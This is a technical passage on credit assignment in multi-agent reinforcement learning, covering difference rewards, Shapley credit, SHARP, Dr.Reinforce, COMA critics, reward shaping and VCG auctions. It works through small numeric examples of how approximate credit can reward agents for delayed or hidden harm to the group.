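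Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of three parts. One is 1 if the team's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and everyone receives it. Another measures how many of the agent's own tool calls were valid. The remaining part is the credit that gives the method its name. For worker $m$ it is

$$\text{credit}_m = R(\tau) - R(\tau^{\setminus m})$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the score of the team's run and $R(\tau^{\setminus m})$ is its score with that worker's part masked out.

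This is a difference reward that compares the full team with the same team missing one worker. Li and colleagues present it as an approximation of the Shapley value because they consider the full calculation intractable. In the Shapley formula, removal from the full group is only one term, with a weight of $1/n$. The approximation is exact when the workers' effects add up independently, but it can be badly wrong when they overlap.

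Suppose the planner would have answered correctly by itself, but two workers return the same wrong date, and either one is enough to mislead it. Masking one worker leaves the other's error in place, so SHARP gives each a credit of 0. A true Shapley average over the two workers would give each −1/2. Likewise, if two workers both find the fact the planner needs, SHARP gives each 0, while the Shapley value would give each 1/2. SHARP therefore has the same weakness that let both firms dump.

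Using a single removal keeps SHARP's worker credit closer to an aligned reward than a Shapley average with deletion would be. Adding a multiple of the shared reward $G$ to a removal credit keeps it aligned, since the sum is still a multiple of $G$ minus a baseline, but only if the masked run doesn't depend on what the worker wrote. SHARP masks the worker but preserves the other agents and their interactions, so if a later message responded to the masked one, some of the worker's influence stays in the baseline.

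SHARP computes the planner's credit differently, by replacing the workers' negative credits with zero, averaging the results, and scaling that average. Since the score is either 0 or 1, a worker's credit can be negative only in a failed run and positive only in a successful one. The planner's credit is therefore zero in every failed run, whether its workers were useless or gave the team a wrong answer it would otherwise have avoided. The shared part of the reward still reflects the failure, but no part of the reward penalizes the planner specifically for calling a worker that did harm.

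Li and colleagues tested SHARP on four sets of questions that require searching and combining information. They compared it with methods including MATPO, which also trains a planner and workers but gives them all the same reward. All the scores below are for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Questions | MATPO | SHARP |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 47.00 | 50.76 |
| GAIA-text | 31.65 | 33.70 |
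| WebWalkerQA | 7.47 | 8.50 |
| FRAMES | 37.10 | 37.29 |
| Average | 30.81 | 32.56 |

The headline gains are larger, averaging 23.66% over single-agent methods and 14.05% over multi-agent ones, but those averages cover many competitors, some of them untrained. Against MATPO, the strongest competitor, the gain is 1.75 points, most of it on MuSiQue and almost none on FRAMES. The gain on MuSiQue was also much smaller for the smallest model in the series, which has 0.6 billion parameters and scored 5.47 with MATPO and 6.29 with SHARP.

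When the researchers removed parts of the credit, MuSiQue accuracy was 47.60 with credit for the planner only and 48.00 with credit for the workers only, compared with a baseline of 47.00. Most of the gain appeared only when the team had both. The baseline's score is the same as MATPO's, so it is less clear how much of the small initial gain came from credit and how much from the reward for valid tool calls.

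Li and colleagues call a worker harmful if its removal credit is negative and useful if it is positive. With SHARP, the share of harmful calls fell from 5.48% to 4.40%, and the share of useful ones rose from 11.03% to 12.96%. The remaining calls, about 83%, had zero credit. Li and colleagues suggest that many of these may be redundant or neutral, but the category also includes workers that duplicated each other's errors. The fall in harmful calls is encouraging, though it comes from the same measure that SHARP trained the workers to improve.

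### Reading a negative credit

An agent's Shapley credit is negative if adding it to the possible groups lowers their scores on average, but adding it to the others who actually acted may not lower the score. Each dumping firm has a credit of −49, but if only one of them stopped dumping, $G$ would fall by 1. Someone who removed the agents with negative credit one at a time, checking $G$ after each removal, would conclude after the first firm that the method was wrong, even though removing both firms raises $G$ by 98.

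A positive credit doesn't prove that an agent did no harm, either. The agent with the noisy machine had a credit of 2, but the group would have been better off by 1 if that agent had left the machine alone. An investigator who wants to know whether an agent made this particular group worse off should look only at the removal term.

The sign also doesn't show who is at fault. Suppose the noisy machine is still worth 5 to A, and B's work is worth 1 in a quiet room, but noise spoils the work and destroys materials worth 4. The two together then score 5 − 4 = 1. A's Shapley credit is 2.5 and B's is −1.5, although B is the one whose materials were destroyed. B's credit is negative because B's decision to work next to the machine lowers $G$ from 5 to 1. The scores of the possible groups don't determine whether A had any right to make the noise.

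Ben-Gal and Tong prove a limit on any such summary. When agents interact, no set of fixed numbers, one per agent, can add up to the score of every possible group. Each firm scores −99 alone, so its number would have to be −99, but the two numbers add up to −198 and the pair's real score is −98. The designer can instead record each agent's contribution separately for every set of agents already present. These contributions add up to the group's score whatever order the agents are added in, and they are the only values that do. Firm 1's contribution would be −99 on a clean river and +1 on a ruined one. The Shapley value averages these into −49, which is not firm 1's effect on either river.

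## Harm that arrives later

On a ruined river, dumping another load changes the group score by only +1, even if the same firm ruined the river a year earlier. The comparison starts from the river's current state, so it includes the earlier damage whether or not the firm dumps again. When harm arrives some time after the action that caused it, starting from the current state can remove the charge altogether.

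Suppose an agent can take 5 from a shared resource. Taking it spoils the resource, and at the next step the others lose 20, whatever the agent then does. If the agent leaves the resource alone, nobody gains or loses anything.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group score when the agent takes the 5 | 5 | −20 | −15 |
| Baseline computed step by step | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Difference reward step by step | 5 | 0 | 5 |
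| Baseline if the agent never touches the resource | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference reward over the whole course of events | 5 | −20 | −15 |

A step-by-step difference reward replaces only the agent's current action in the counterfactual. If an action raises $G$ by 5 at step 1 but spoils a resource, causing a loss of 20 at step 2, the resource is already spoiled in both the actual and counterfactual terms at step 2. The loss therefore cancels, as unrelated noise would, and the agent's rewards total 5 even though its action lowered $G$ by 15 overall.

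The alignment theorem holds for each step separately but not for the total, because it requires a baseline that the agent's action cannot change. Here the baseline at step 2 is −20 if the agent took the 5 and 0 if it did not.

### Clamping everything the action affects

Wolpert and Tumer deal with this by replacing more than the action. They write the whole history of the system, $\zeta$, as a list of the states of all the agents at every time step. The effect set of an agent's action at time $\tau$ is every entry in that list, for any agent and any time from $\tau$ on, that a change in the action would alter. (Formally, these are the entries with a non-zero derivative. That covers only small changes, so for an agent with a few separate actions the set has to include whatever any of them could alter.) Clamping a set $\sigma$ of entries means overwriting them with fixed values, and the agent's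 reward is

$$G(\zeta) - G(\mathrm{CL}_\sigma(\zeta))$$

where $\mathrm{CL}_\sigma(\zeta)$ is the history after clamping.

**Theorem.** If $\sigma$ is the effect set of the agent's action at time $\tau$, this reward is aligned with $G$ over the whole history.

**Proof.** Changing the action alters only entries in $\sigma$, and the clamped history has fixed values for all of them. The second term is therefore the same whatever the agent does, so the reward changes by exactly as much as $G$. ∎

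The clamped values need not be the ones that would have occurred. In the example, the effect set contains the agent's action and the condition of the resource at step 2. If the designer clamps the resource to "intact", the baseline is 0, and the agent receives −15 for taking the 5 and 0 for leaving it. If the designer clamps the resource to "spoiled", the baseline is −20, for a physically impossible history in which the resource spoiled although nobody touched it. The agent then receives −15 + 20 = 5 for taking and 0 + 20 = 20 for leaving, so leaving is still better by 15.

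Wolpert and Tumer regard this freedom as a crucial strength. The designer needs only a record of what happened, the effect set and a formula for $G$, and doesn't have to work out how events would have unfolded without the action.

As with some of the earlier baselines, the level of the reward may not indicate whether an agent did harm. With the resource clamped to "spoiled", an agent that did great damage gets a positive reward of 5. The designer also has to know which later events an action could alter, which is much of what a simulation would have revealed. If the effect set omits some of these events, part of the delayed harm cancels again. If the set is too large, noise returns because clamped entries no longer cancel. If an action's effects eventually spread to all 401 agents in the workshop, the effect set would include all their later payoffs, and the agent would be learning from the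 shared reward for that period.

Wolpert and Tumer sometimes leave entries out on purpose when they expect the effects through them to be too small to matter. Le and Ta's 2026 dependence graphs are close to estimated effect sets. In the example, their method would count the others' loss of 20.

### Routing with congestion that lasts

The routing simulations in the same paper contain a delayed harm of this kind. The cost of sending a packet through a router depends on the router's average load over recent time steps. A packet sent now therefore raises the cost for packets that arrive later.

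An appendix gives the example of a single router that sends a packet at each step over link A, which costs $x^2$, or link B, which costs $x$, where $x$ is the share of recent packets that used the link. If the router always picks the currently cheaper link, about 61.8% of packets take A, and each link costs 0.382. But one more packet on A adds a total of 0.764 to the costs of later packets, while one more on B adds 0.382. The average cost would fall from 0.382 to 0.369 if 54.9% of packets took A. Minimising the cost of all current traffic is therefore not enough to minimise cost over time.

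In the main simulations, networks of five to eighteen routers received traffic in waves, and every packet arrived before the next wave began. Each agent controlled one router's choices for one destination. Wolpert and Tumer simplified the effect set by leaving out how an agent's choice affected what other agents learned and how routers responded to the changed loads. They also left out the added harm to later waves, so that each agent could receive its reward right after a wave. But they included all traffic in the wave bound for the same destination, even at distant routers, which adds noise but does not reduce alignment.

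The reward therefore penalized agents for congestion they caused within a wave, but not for congestion that lasted into later waves. Wolpert and Tumer acknowledge that this makes even a version with full knowledge of the loads suboptimal over time, and they expect a better effect set to improve the results.

The paper compares these agents with shortest-path routers that knew the exact load on every router. The learning agents had to guess from the outcome of the most similar past situation. The paper reports that the cost per packet was up to 32% higher with shortest-path routing, but its figures for one small, lightly loaded network show a gap of about 41% (8.35 against 5.93).

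The paper lists costs before and after new links were added for 26 combinations of network, cost function and traffic. With shortest-path routing, the new links raised the cost per packet in 18 of them, by as much as 31%. With the learning agents, they raised it in five, by at most 7%. So the agents mostly avoided Braess' paradox, the effect that made the new road harm all six travellers.

In these runs, however, the version with full knowledge made some of the learning agents' decisions, to imitate a better learning method than their own crude one. Without that help, the learning agents did about as well as shortest-path routing in the road network with the six travellers, and worse than it in a larger network with more choices. The results are good evidence for charging agents for harm to current traffic, but they don't test a charge for harm to later traffic.

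### Dr.Reinforce

A more recent method adds up difference rewards over time. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, start from REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that credits each action with the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. Their version, Dr.Reinforce, replaces each of those rewards with a difference reward whose baseline averages over the agent's current policy:

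$$\Delta G^i_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \gamma^l \Big[ R(s_{t+l}, z_{t+l}) - \sum_b \pi_i(b \mid s_{t+l})\, R\big(s_{t+l}, (z_{-i,t+l}, b)\big) \Big]$$

Here $R$ is the group's score for one step, $s$ is the state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, a number up to 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Dr.Reinforce requires the value of $R$ for actions the agent did not take. If the designer has no formula for $R$, a second version, Dr.ReinforceR, trains a neural network to predict it from the state and the joint action. This is easier than training COMA's critic, which predicts the whole future return. The network for $R$ learns from rewards the group received, while the critic learns partly from its own changing estimates.

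Castellini and colleagues tested both versions with three, five and eight agents on a 10 × 10 grid. In one task, rovers had to spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding. In the other, predators had to stay close to a prey that moved at random. With exact rewards, the agents learned good policies in both tasks and at every team size. With predicted rewards, they did nearly as well at chasing the prey but fell behind in the larger rover teams. They still did better than agents trained with COMA.

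### Testing the convergence theorem

Castellini and colleagues also offer a proof that Dr.Reinforce converges to a local optimum of the group's long-run return. The proof relies on the claim that everything subtracted in the formula above is a baseline that doesn't change the average update.

The spoiled resource is a counterexample. Suppose the agent currently takes the 5 half the time, and $\gamma = 1$. The average reward at step 1 is 2.5, so the difference reward is 2.5 for taking and −2.5 for leaving. At step 2 the agent's action changes nothing, so the difference reward is 0 whether or not the resource is spoiled.

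| Learning signal | Take the 5 | Leave it | Push towards taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual return | −15 | 0 | −15 |
| Dr.Reinforce | 2.5 | −2.5 | 5 |
| COMA with an exact critic | −7.5 | 7.5 | −15 |

The push in the last column is the signal for taking minus the signal for leaving. Policy gradient uses this difference to adjust the probability of taking. Dr.Reinforce pushes the agent towards spoiling the resource.

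The proof wrongly treats the subtracted sum as independent of the agent's current action. That sum contains baselines for later states, and those states depend partly on the current action. In the example, the sum is 2.5 − 20 = −17.5 after taking and 2.5 after leaving, so subtracting it removes the delayed harm from the signal.

Any difference reward with this kind of baseline averages zero in every state, as aristocrat utility did. Later difference rewards therefore add only noise to an action's credit, whatever state the action leads to, and the expected update depends only on the action's immediate effect on $R$. The theorem would hold if agents' actions did not influence later states, but then there would be no delayed harm to charge for.

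In *Improved Representations for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Castellini (2022) shows that the baseline is biased when agents see only part of the state and act on their own history of observations, because later histories depend on the current action. He keeps the theorem for agents that see the whole state, although later states also depend on the current action. Among other repairs, he suggests keeping the weights in the average constant or basing them on the history up to the current step. Neither would charge an agent for spoiling the resource, because both still compute the later baseline after the resource is spoiled.

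The method still did well in the grid experiments. In the rover task, a step towards an uncovered landmark usually raises the reward at once, so the immediate effect is a good guide. The method's success with the predators is harder to explain, since a predator far from the prey can't change the immediate reward by moving. The policy network may have applied what it learned close to the prey to positions farther away.

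Castellini later tested the version with predicted rewards on a set of StarCraft II battles. It almost always collected at least as much reward as the other methods he tested, including COMA, but it won few of the hardest battles. COMA did better in one scenario, which had many suicide attackers. Castellini suspects that his agents chose the most rewarding action at each step and never found the winning strategy. The algebra above predicts this behaviour in every scenario.

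### Predicting or replaying what follows

COMA gets the sign right in the table because its critic predicts the whole return. An exact critic would assign −15 to taking the 5 and 0 to leaving it, so a single comparison at step 1 includes the loss at step 2. The agent's signal includes the others' later loss only if the critic has learned to predict it.

Discounting can also make the charge too small to prevent the harm. If the loss of 20 comes $k$ steps after the agent takes the 5, the choice has a discounted value of $5 - 20\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is −13 when the loss comes at the next step, but 0.4 when it comes 14 steps later, so the agent learns to spoil the resource. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value doesn't become positive until the delay reaches 138 steps. Spoiling the resource is the right behaviour if the designer cares that much less about later losses, but not if the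 designer lowered $\gamma$ only to make learning easier.

Agogino and Tumer show in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems* that credit over time can be treated as credit across agents. They take a single agent and assign a separate decision-maker, called a node, to each state it can visit. The group score is the sum of the rewards along the agent's path. To remove a node, they replace its action with a null action that ends the episode, so no further rewards follow.

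A node's difference reward is then the sum of all rewards from its action onward. For the node that takes the 5, this is −15. The method is equivalent to Monte Carlo estimation, a standard learning method that credits an action with everything that follows it. It counts all delayed harm, but it also credits the node with later rewards that the node did not influence. If the node that takes the 5 could not observe later rewards and left them out, its difference reward would be 5 and would no longer be aligned.

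When the agents are language models, the designer can sometimes rerun what follows an action, as Chen and colleagues' C3 does. For the spoiled resource, this would give final scores of −15 and 0 without a critic. However, C3's rankings became unreliable in a long chain of agents. Ng and colleagues' version of VCG also counts later losses, but it relies on the agents' own forecasts of them.

### Potential-based difference rewards

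Another approach moves the charge to an earlier step without changing its total. In potential-based reward shaping, the designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward whenever the system moves from $s$ to $s'$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the additions cancel except at the ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

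If the last state always has a potential of 0, the total shaping reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which no action can affect. Shaping therefore does not change the Nash equilibria.

*Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) combines shaping with difference rewards in two ways. One, called CaP (counterfactual as potential), gives the agent $G$ plus shaping and uses the group's score without the agent as the potential. Suppose this potential is −20 once the resource is spoiled and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 1$. An agent that takes the 5 receives 5 − 20 = −15 at step 1 and −20 + 20 = 0 at step 2. The penalty comes when the agent causes the harm, which makes the lesson easier to learn. A poor choice of potential would not change the total of −15. With a potential of 10 for the spoiled resource, the agent would receive 15 and then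 −30.

The other combination, DRiP, adds shaping to the step-by-step difference reward, using a potential that the designer writes by hand. It preserves the equilibria of the game that the difference reward creates, which may differ from those of $G$. In the spoiled resource example, the total is 5 whatever the potential, so DRiP cannot restore the missing charge. Devlin and colleagues infer from an earlier theorem that difference rewards must change the equilibria in some problem, but they do not construct one. The spoiled resource is such a problem, because leaving it alone is best for $G$ while taking the 5 is best under the step-by-step reward.

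In their experiments, though, DRiP did best. In one task, 100 agents chose among five sections of a beach, each pleasant only with about seven visitors. In the one-step version, DRiP with a helpful potential settled 23.8 times faster than the difference reward alone. In the other task, four agents searched a grid for places worth observing. On the larger grid, DRiP improved on the difference reward by 196%, using a potential that drew agents away from the centre. CaP did better than the shared reward in both tasks.

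Neither task has a resource that an agent can spoil. An agent's past moves affect the group only through its current position, which disappears when the agent is removed. As long as the others don't react to the agent, comparing each step with and without it clamps the whole effect set, and the step-by-step reward is aligned over time. Damage to a resource, however, would remain after the designer removed the agent.

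### Harm through what others learn

Other agents usually do react to an agent's action, and when they are learning, the reaction can last. Suppose the workshop agent takes the machine, which lowers $G$ by 3. One of the neighbours that had to wait learns from this to arrive first, and takes the machine itself on a later day, which lowers $G$ by another 3. The first agent's action has lowered $G$ by 6 in total, but its difference reward for that day is −3. The second loss is counted in the neighbour's reward, so the first agent's reward does not discourage it from teaching others to behave badly.

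An agent's choice changes the rewards of others, which changes the data they learn from and then their later decisions. This is one of the effects that Wolpert and Tumer left out of their routing agents' rewards. They also point out that a designer's guess about effect sets can become true because the rewards are based on it. If the designer gives two agents the same reward on the assumption that each affects the other, each one's reward depends on what the other does. As they learn from those rewards, each comes to influence the other's behaviour, even if the original guess was wrong.

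A designer could charge the workshop agent for the full 6 by repeating the neighbour's training without the agent's action, but this is rarely practical for one action, let alone for all of them. Clamping the neighbour's later behaviour would avoid the retraining, but the neighbour's payoffs on all those days would then stay in the agent's reward, including any variation unrelated to the machine.

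## What goes wrong when the credit is estimated

When a designer can't rerun events, a learned model usually has to predict the scores the reruns would have produced. Some of the model's mistakes only slow learning, but others let an agent earn more reward by doing harm.

Suppose an agent has three actions. Action A gives a group score $G$ of 10. Action B would give 12, but it harms the other agents by 5, so $G$ is 7. The comparison action gives 6. A critic predicts $G$ correctly for A and the comparison action but misses the harm from B.

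| | Action A | Action B | Comparison action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual $G$ | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Critic's prediction | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Difference between two predictions | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Observed $G$ minus predicted baseline | 4 | 1 | 0 |

If both terms of the difference reward come from the critic, B's reward is 2 higher than A's, and the agent learns the action that leaves the group 3 worse off. If the designer keeps the observed $G$ and uses the critic only for the baseline, A's reward is 3 higher than B's, which is correct.

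The gap between A's and B's credit stays correct even if the baseline is wrong. If the critic predicted 9 for the comparison action instead of 6, A would earn 1 and B would earn −2, which is still a gap of 3. Ben-Gal and Tong prove for policy gradients in general that no error in the predicted baseline can change the average update, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the agent's own action. They also require that the critic be fixed during the update or trained on separate data, because a critic that has just been trained on this outcome carries some information about the action. The guarantee doesn't cover credit computed as the difference between two predictions, since the first prediction depends on what the agent did.

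An error in the first prediction matters only if it differs between actions. A critic that overestimated A, B and the comparison action by 5 each would still rank them correctly. B looks better than A only if the critic overestimates B by at least 3 more than it overestimates A. If the critic accounted for 3 of the 5 that the others lose, it would predict 9 for B, and the agent would still choose A.

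An error in the baseline misleads anyone who reads the credits as a record of harm. With the baseline of 9, B appears to have lowered $G$ by 2, although it raised $G$ by 1 relative to the comparison action. Ben-Gal and Tong show that the full error in the baseline carries over to the credit.

Errors that don't change the average update can still add noise, which can slow learning. In Ben-Gal and Tong's small simulated systems, the less noisy signal led to faster learning in 36 of 40 pairs where both signals had the correct average. Noise also limits how large the updates can be. When Ben-Gal and Tong doubled the highest learning rate used in their main nine-agent test, all six copies trained on the shared reward collapsed, as did three of the six trained on the removal estimate.

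### Predicting one term or both

COMA takes both terms from its critic. If the agent in the example picks A and B equally often, the critic's average prediction is 11, so COMA credits A with −1 and B with +1. Subtracting 11 from the observed scores instead would give −1 and −4, which correctly favours A. The harmful error is therefore in COMA's first term, and changing the baseline would not remove it.

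Dr.ReinforceR learns to predict the group's reward for one step, but it uses the prediction only for the baseline and keeps the observed reward. Castellini and colleagues prove that errors in this prediction do not change the average update. The proof is sound for a single step, but over several steps the method still misses delayed harm. In their work on target tracking and coverage, Liu and colleagues go further by calculating the difference rewards exactly during training. They use a critic only to estimate the value of the current state, which is the same for all of an agent's actions.

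Foerster and colleagues chose not to learn a separate model of the reward because it would add another source of approximation error to a method that already had a critic. A critic can also average out luck that remains in the observed $G$ and give a signal before the final score is known. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) argues that training for language models could rely on critics far more than it does now. In its method, a critic scores the state reached after each short chunk of text, so the model can learn without finishing its answer. Where possible, the critic also gets a correct solution from an earlier attempt to compare with. A critic that judges harm to other agents will seldom have such a solution.

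The evidence from teams of language models is less favourable to critics. Chen and colleagues tested how well two methods ranked alternative messages from the first agent in a chain of two, using the average final score over 16 fresh runs from each message as the reference. A critic's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the reference, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relation. C3, which replays the rest of the chain, reached 0.69 with four runs per message, close to the 0.73 correlation between two sets of 16 runs. Training the critic on two and four times as much data did not close the gap.

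C3's errors, by contrast, shrink with more runs. If C3 splits eight runs between two messages, the variance of a message's credit is half the variance of a single run's score. With 32 runs, it is an eighth of the single-run variance. The critic can score a message without new runs, but in this test it was a poor guide to which message was better.

### Estimates from local information

An agent may not know what the others did, or even the formula for $G$. *Approximating Difference Evaluations with Local Information* (Colby, Curran and Tumer, 2015) assumed that each agent knows only its own state, its own action and a broadcast value of $G$. In the paper's bar problem, 1,000 agents chose among ten nights, each with a capacity of ten. Each agent kept a running average of $G$ for each night, and its reward was the observed $G$ minus the average for one default night.

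These agents learned much more slowly than agents with exact difference rewards but reached nearly the same performance, almost ten times that of agents on the shared reward. This is surprising because the estimated baseline is a single number at any given moment, so subtracting it cannot cancel the effect of what the other 999 agents did that week. That noise falls as the other agents settle into habits, but this should help agents on the shared reward too. One possible explanation is that subtracting the average keeps an agent's stored values near zero, so it is less likely to stick with the first night it tried.

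*Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions* (Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues, 2016) gives the full procedure, in which an agent updates its running average with the new score before calculating its reward. This order can make a worse action look better. Suppose the stored average for the comparison action is 50, which is far too high, and each new score has a weight of 0.1. Action A scores 10 and earns 10 − 50 = −40. The comparison action scores only 6, but that score first lowers the average to 45.6, so the agent earns 6 − 45.6 = −39.6. Ben-Gal and Tong's condition on training data rules out this kind of leak. The effect shrinks as the average approaches the true score.

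The 2016 paper also tested rovers that had to observe points of interest, with a small neural network in place of the running averages.

| | 10 rovers | 100 rovers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance relative to exact difference rewards | 88% | 79% |
| Improvement over the shared reward | 23% | 49% |
| Random states in which the learned model had the right sign | 94% | 78% |

For the last row, the researchers made one random move in each of a million random states and checked whether the model's sign matched the sign of the change in $G$. Where the signs don't match, a reward built from the model alone could encourage a move that lowers $G$.

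Colby and colleagues write that an estimated difference reward is no longer guaranteed to be aligned with $G$. One reason, in the rover experiments, is that each rover had a population of candidate policies, and each candidate's baseline was predicted by its own network. A candidate that achieved a $G$ of 10 with a predicted baseline of 9 would get a reward of 1, while one that achieved 7 with a predicted baseline of 5 would get 2. The baseline's error no longer cancels when candidates are compared, because it differs between them. Even so, the estimated rewards beat the shared reward, and by more in the larger team, where the shared reward is noisier.

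### Actions the critic has rarely seen

A critic learns mostly from the actions agents take, but a difference reward needs predictions for actions they did not take. Castellini and colleagues tested their reward network and COMA's critic on situations that the agents' own policies produced, and on states and actions sampled uniformly from all possibilities. In the rover task, the reward network's errors on the uniform samples grew with the size of the team. COMA's critic had larger errors on those samples and overestimated most values. In the predator task, it underestimated most values, and with five or eight predators COMA did worse than agents that simply learned from the shared reward.

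Some of these errors correct themselves. If the critic overrates B, the agent tries B more often, the group scores 7, and the critic's prediction comes down. If the critic underrates A, the agent avoids A and the critic gets no data to correct the error. Lasting errors are therefore more likely to be underestimates of good actions than overestimates of bad ones. But even when an error is corrected, the correction may come too late. Castellini and colleagues suspect that some policies settled on poor behaviour before the predictions became accurate.

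Rare harm takes longer to correct. Suppose B does 500 of harm to the others one time in 100 and none otherwise, so the average harm is still 5. There is a 60% chance that the harm never occurs in 50 tries. If it doesn't, the critic predicts 12 for B, which is also the average of the observed scores. Keeping the observed $G$ protects against a critic that overlooks recorded harm, but it can't account for harm that hasn't happened yet.

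Castellini and colleagues also added artificial noise to the values used in the baseline. Noise that was as likely to be positive as negative mostly cancelled when they averaged over the agent's actions. Setting some of the values to zero distorted the credits much more, especially in the rover task, where most states carry a reward. In a one-step problem, neither kind of noise would change the average update, because both affect only the baseline. The zeros would still mislead someone who used the credits to find out which agent did harm.

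### When a remedy for noise creates a harmful error

The doubly robust estimate in the router example was noisy because it divides by the probability that the router picks an answer. Setting a minimum for the divisor would reduce the noise, but Ben-Gal and Tong's proof that the estimate trains agents correctly requires dividing by the exact probabilities.

Suppose agent 1's answer is wrong and agent 2's is right. The model correctly predicts 0 for agent 1's answer but only 0.4 for agent 2's. The router picks agent 1's answer half the time if agent 1 writes in a plain style, and 99% of the time if it writes in a polished style. The designer never divides by less than 0.1.

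| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Average group score | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| True removal contribution of agent 1 | −0.50 | −0.99 |
| Average estimate with the minimum | −0.50 | −0.46 |

For the plain style, the minimum has no effect and the estimate is right on average. For the polished style, the router picks agent 2's answer 1% of the time, so that answer's estimated score averages 0.4 + 0.01 × 0.6/0.1 = 0.46 instead of 1. The estimate misses more than half of the group's loss when agent 1 displaces that answer. As a result, agent 1 earns more for the polished style, even though that style lowers the group's score from 0.50 to 0.01. The estimated charge shrinks as an agent displaces a good answer more completely.

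### Sampled Shapley values

A Shapley credit estimated from a small sample of random orders can have the wrong sign. When all eight firms on the river dump, a firm's contribution is −99 if it comes first in the order and +1 otherwise. The average is −11.5, with a standard deviation of 33. After $m$ random orders, the standard error is $33/\sqrt{m}$, which is about 10 for ten orders and 3.3 for 100.

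With ten orders, a particular firm has a 26% chance of never coming first. Its credit is then +1, as if dumping did no harm. On average this happens to about two of the eight firms, while others are overcharged. The credits still add up to $G$, so checking the total would not reveal the problem.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, gives a number of orders that is always enough. If contributions span a range of $r$, the error stays within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ once

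$$m \ge \frac{r^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

For an error of at most 5 with 95% probability, this gives 738 orders. The usual normal approximation suggests about 170 would be enough here. Either way, halving the error takes four times as many orders. The number needed for one agent's credit doesn't grow with the number of agents if the range stays the same. But eight firms have only 256 possible groups, so the designer might as well evaluate them all.

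Choosing the orders well can help more than using more of them. If the designer takes one order and rotates it so that each firm comes first once, the eight resulting orders give every firm an estimated credit of exactly −11.5. The estimate is exact only because a firm's contribution here depends only on whether it comes first.

For a learner, sampling errors average out if the designer draws new orders for every update. If the designer draws ten orders once and reuses them, the same firms keep getting credit for dumping as long as the others dump. A learned model can also replace some of the evaluations, as in Ben-Gal and Tong's critic, which predicts $G$ from part of the outputs. The average update stays correct if the designer subtracts the critic's prediction for the group without the agent from the observed $G$, but it may not if the designer subtracts one prediction from another, as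 with actions A and B.

### VCG payments with an approximate optimum

A VCG mechanism can go wrong even if every number in it is exact, because it also has to find the best outcome, which takes too long for many problems. Liu and colleagues point out that even a single allocation of robots to overlapping tasks is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. An auctioneer may therefore use a quick rule that usually finds a good outcome.

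Suppose two identical items are for sale. Bidder A wants both and values the pair at 10, while B and C each want one and value it at 9. Giving one item each to B and C is best, for a total value of 18. A greedy rule goes through the bids from highest to lowest and fills each one if enough items are left, so it gives both items to A.

Without A, the rule would serve B and C, who would get a total of 18. With A they get nothing, so Clarke's rule charges A 18 and leaves it with 10 − 18 = −8. If A bids 8 instead, the rule serves B and C first, and A gets nothing, pays nothing and ends at 0. So honesty is no longer A's best strategy, and an honest bidder can lose by taking part.

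The charge is accurate, since A's honest bid does lower the total from 18 to 10 under this rule. B can also gain from a false bid. If it bids 11, the rule serves B and then C. B pays 10 − 9 = 1, because the others would have had 10 without it and C has 9 with it, so B keeps 8 instead of 0. Either false bid raises the true total to 18. A VCG payment ties a bidder's payoff to the total, so a bidder gains by making a flawed rule choose a better outcome. The honesty proof fails because it assumes that the mechanism finds the best outcome for the reported values.

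For programs in training, the designer might welcome such corrections. In an auction they are a problem, because each bidder must guess how the rule will fail and what the others will bid, and the auctioneer no longer learns the true values. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2007) showed that nearly every reasonable approximate rule for auctions of several items has this problem when combined with VCG payments.

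Parkes describes the repairs as aiming to simplify the mechanism's task while keeping honesty the best strategy. One repair is to fix a smaller range of outcomes before seeing any bids, then find the exact best outcome within it, so that the honesty proof applies unchanged. If the auctioneer sells the two items only as a pair, A wins and pays 9, for a gain of 1. The total is 10 instead of 18, though with two items this restriction always achieves at least half of the best total. If the auctioneer never sells both items to one bidder, B and C win and the total is 18. But if B and C each valued an item at only 2, that restriction would produce a total of 4 instead of 10.

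Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham proposed another repair, which keeps the greedy rule but charges each winner the lowest bid with which it would still have won. Bidding honestly is then each bidder's best strategy if each wants one particular bundle and gets nothing from anything less. A would pay 9 and keep 1. However, this payment no longer charges A for the harm it does, because its presence leaves the others 18 worse off.

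Nisan and Ronen suggested a third approach, in which bidders can help improve the outcome without lying. Along with its honest bid, A could ask the auctioneer to also run the rule as if A had bid 8. The auctioneer compares the two outcomes using the original bids, finds totals of 10 and 18, and chooses the second. A ends at 0, as it would have by bidding 8, and has no reason to misreport unless it knows of a useful false bid that it could not suggest.

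### Checks that reveal a harmful error

The most direct way to check an estimated credit is to rerun events with the agent removed, or with its action replaced, and measure the change in $G$. In the first example, the rerun would show that action B raised $G$ by 1, while the critic's estimate was 6. For action A, both numbers would be 4. The designer needs to test several actions in the same situation, because an error is harmful only to the extent that it differs between actions.

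A critic with a smaller average error can still rank actions less accurately. The critic in the example is off by 5 for one action and exact for the other two, an average of 1.7, yet it gives the highest value to the harmful action. A critic that overrated every action by 5 would have three times the average error but rank them all correctly. Chen and colleagues' comparison of rankings is therefore more informative than a measure of overall accuracy. They used fresh runs for the reference because testing an estimate against the runs that produced it would partly compare the estimate with itself.

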